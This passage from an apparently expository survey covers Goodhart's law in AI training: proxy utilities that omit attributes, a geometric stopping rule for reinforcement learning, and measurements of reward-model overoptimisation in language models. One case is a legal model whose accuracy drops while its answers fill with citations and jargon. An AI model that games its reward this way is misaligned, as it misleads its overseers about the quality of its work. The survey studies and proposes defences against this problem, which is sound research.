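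The condition is also too strong, because no utility function that is bounded below satisfies it. If utility never falls below some level u, the set in the condition contains every state, so it extends without limit towards low attributes. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. Optimising x from (3, 3) is still harmful, but Compactness fails.

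He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some omitted attribute is above its lower bound. The first theorem then implies that the proxy optimum can't be a true optimum. In the example, the true optimum has x = y ≈ 3.32 and utility of about 6.64, so optimising the proxy gives 2.40 less true utility than the optimum, whatever the starting point.

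Actual Balance holds when some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its bound has lower utility than the starting state. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves utility lower than it was at the start. The condition holds for a start at (3, 3), because no feasible state with y = 0 has utility above 4.25, but it fails for a start at (2, 2). It also holds for the recommendation system above, where the best attainable utility without any content diversity is 17.3, below the starting value of 17.6.

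Given the first theorem, Actual Balance is close to a restatement of the harm it predicts, but designers may be able to judge it without a numerical measure of utility. They only have to decide whether losing an attribute completely would be worse than the present state, whatever they gained in return. All these results concern the limit of optimisation and don't establish how soon the harm begins.

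### Including every attribute

A proxy that includes every attribute can still trade them off wrongly. In the recommendation example, if the proxy gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the other attributes, its optimum has revenue just below 10 and the others at about 0.1, for a true utility of 10.3. Leaving out diversity and well-being altogether gives a higher true utility of 14.1.

Cross and colleagues show how large this kind of loss can get when the set of feasible states is bounded. Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Optimising some proxy that increases with every attribute leads to a true utility of η or less if and only if the frontier contains a point with true utility of η or less. In the recommendation example, the worst frontier points have one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero,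 so optimising such a proxy can't push true utility below 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the rate at which utility rises with it, divided by the rate at which the cost rises. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement quality have sensitivities of 0.25, compared with about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers should increase revenue and engagement quality. When all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop.

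They prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves true utility near the current state, as long as the optimiser doesn't waste resources. If designers instead pair the most and least sensitive attributes and hold all others fixed, repeated updates converge to the true optimum. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on utility, whereas designers use a proxy because they can't measure these things. He considers the more modest rule of stopping whenever true utility starts to fall. The designers then need to know only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to see if the harm is delayed or has other causes.

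### Turning at the edge of the policy space

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric reason for the rise and fall in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so it is linear in the frequencies. With finitely many states and actions, the possible frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

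Steepest ascent on the proxy starts in a straight line. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the true reward also rises along this line. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it can't continue in the same direction, so it turns and follows the face. The true reward may fall along the new direction even though the proxy still rises.

The simplest case is a single choice among three actions, A, B and C. Suppose their proxy rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and their true rewards are 2, 3 and 0. The policy starts by choosing each action with probability 1/3.

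| Point on the path | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| First edge | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 |

Until it reaches the edge, the policy improves mainly by choosing C less often, since C is the worst action under both rewards. After that, it can raise the proxy reward only by replacing B with A, which lowers the true reward.

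Karwowski and colleagues tested how often stronger optimisation of a proxy lowers the true reward in small simulated environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated decision problems. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random reward, and the true reward fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for deployed systems. Developers don't choose proxies at random, and a learned proxy's errors may be concentrated among the policies that optimisation favours.

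### The price of stopping early

The geometry also gives a stopping rule for developers who know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Moving in a direction more than 90° − θ from the proxy can lower some reward within θ of the proxy, and that reward could be the true one. Developers should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of its reward vector. Before applying the rule, they remove the part of the vector that doesn't affect how policies are ranked.

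In the three-action example, the angle is about 38° and the length is 2.16, so the threshold is 1.34. Along the edge from B to A, the proxy gains 0.71 per unit of distance, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops on reaching the edge. True reward there is 2.4, its highest value on the path. Stopping prevents the later fall in true reward but doesn't correct the proxy, and the best policy, always choosing B, would earn 3.

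The rule can also give up real gains. If the proxy in this example were exactly right but the developers still allowed for an angle of 38°, they would stop at a reward of 2.6 when 3 was available. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It gave up less when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the developers underestimate the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

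### Measurements on language models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established the standard experimental design in a 2023 paper. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on its judgements. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose with roughly the square root of the KL divergence, then fell.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used this design for creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using votes as the measure of quality. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, and these judges then repeatedly chose between pairs of new stories from the policy in training. They rated the policy with Elo scores computed from the gold judge's pairwise comparisons.

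A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict agreed with the gold judge on 60.0% of fixed story pairs before training on gold verdicts and 83.2% after. The policy that used the trained judge was better at its peak, with a gold rating of 803. By step 460 its rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy that used the untrained judge.

The same pattern appeared when Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of trained judge. At every size, judges that reasoned first were more accurate on the fixed pairs than judges that answered directly, yet the direct judges led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The covariance identity may explain this, since accuracy on human-written stories doesn't measure how proxy and true value covary among the policy's later outputs. However, the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning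 itself may not be the cause. The gold judge is also a proxy, agreeing with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the true objective is easier to check because legal questions have known answers. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the average proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

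The KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007. This is probably a per-token average, because such a small divergence over whole answers could change accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points. A KL limit therefore means little unless developers know whether it applies per token or to the whole answer.

Another approach is to correct the proxy during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly refits the reward model to account for the change in the policy's outputs. Ordinary training gave a win rate of 59.7% according to a gold model. The new method gave 68.6% after two rounds, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, so the gains had nearly levelled off by the fifth round.

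### How much optimisation can the data support?

More comparisons make a proxy more reliable, so they should allow stronger optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Developers have M comparisons, a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

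σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K follows from a general inequality relating averages under two distributions. Here it bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimising over t gives σ√(2K). The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the policy has no information about any others. Even always picking the best of N normally distributed rewards would give an expected gain of at most σ√(2 log N).

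Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and each response is relevant to one prompt in a thousand. Then log(1 + 2pM) is about 6.4, so raising the KL budget above 6.4 can't lift the limit above 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful budget to 8.7 and the limit to only 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold reward and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. They also prove that for any KL budget, a well-chosen set of comparisons and a suitable proxy can achieve a gain of the same general form. A shortage of comparisons therefore limits the gain but doesn't by itself make true reward fall. True reward falls only if the proxy gives high scores to responses with low true reward, as in the three-answer example.

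### A crude proxy with limited optimisation

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Their baseline is the best policy that developers could choose without knowing either the environment or the true reward. This policy achieves little but also does little harm. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value is below a threshold that lies between the baseline's value and the value an agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated reward.

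Marklund and colleagues' first theorem gives a minimum number of bits. This is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the proxy must cover in case some outcomes turn out unattainable. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, optimising an unrelated reward gives about 0.01, and no particular outcome is attainable with an average probability above one in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than many preference datasets contain. They argue that real outcomes, such as the full future record of a company's software, would require vastly more.

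The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. An extension lets groups of outcomes share a reward, but the groups remain independent. Reward models depend on generalising, so the bound may greatly overstate what they need.

Another theorem, Goldilocks' Law, shows that even a very crude proxy can be useful if optimisation is weak enough. For any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a pressure λ at which the agent does better than the baseline on average. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. By the covariance identity, true value rises at λ = 0 at a rate equal to the average covariance between the proxy and true values of these policies. A proxy with a little correct information can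 make this covariance positive, so a small enough pressure helps.

The theorem assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, and an agent that knows the environment and maximises the penalised proxy exactly. It also assumes that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing. It proves that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but doesn't provide a way to find them or show how large the improvement is. In the three-answer example, every pressure between 0 and 6.21 improves on the reference policy, but a developer couldn't calculate that upper limit without knowing how often exploiting answers occur.
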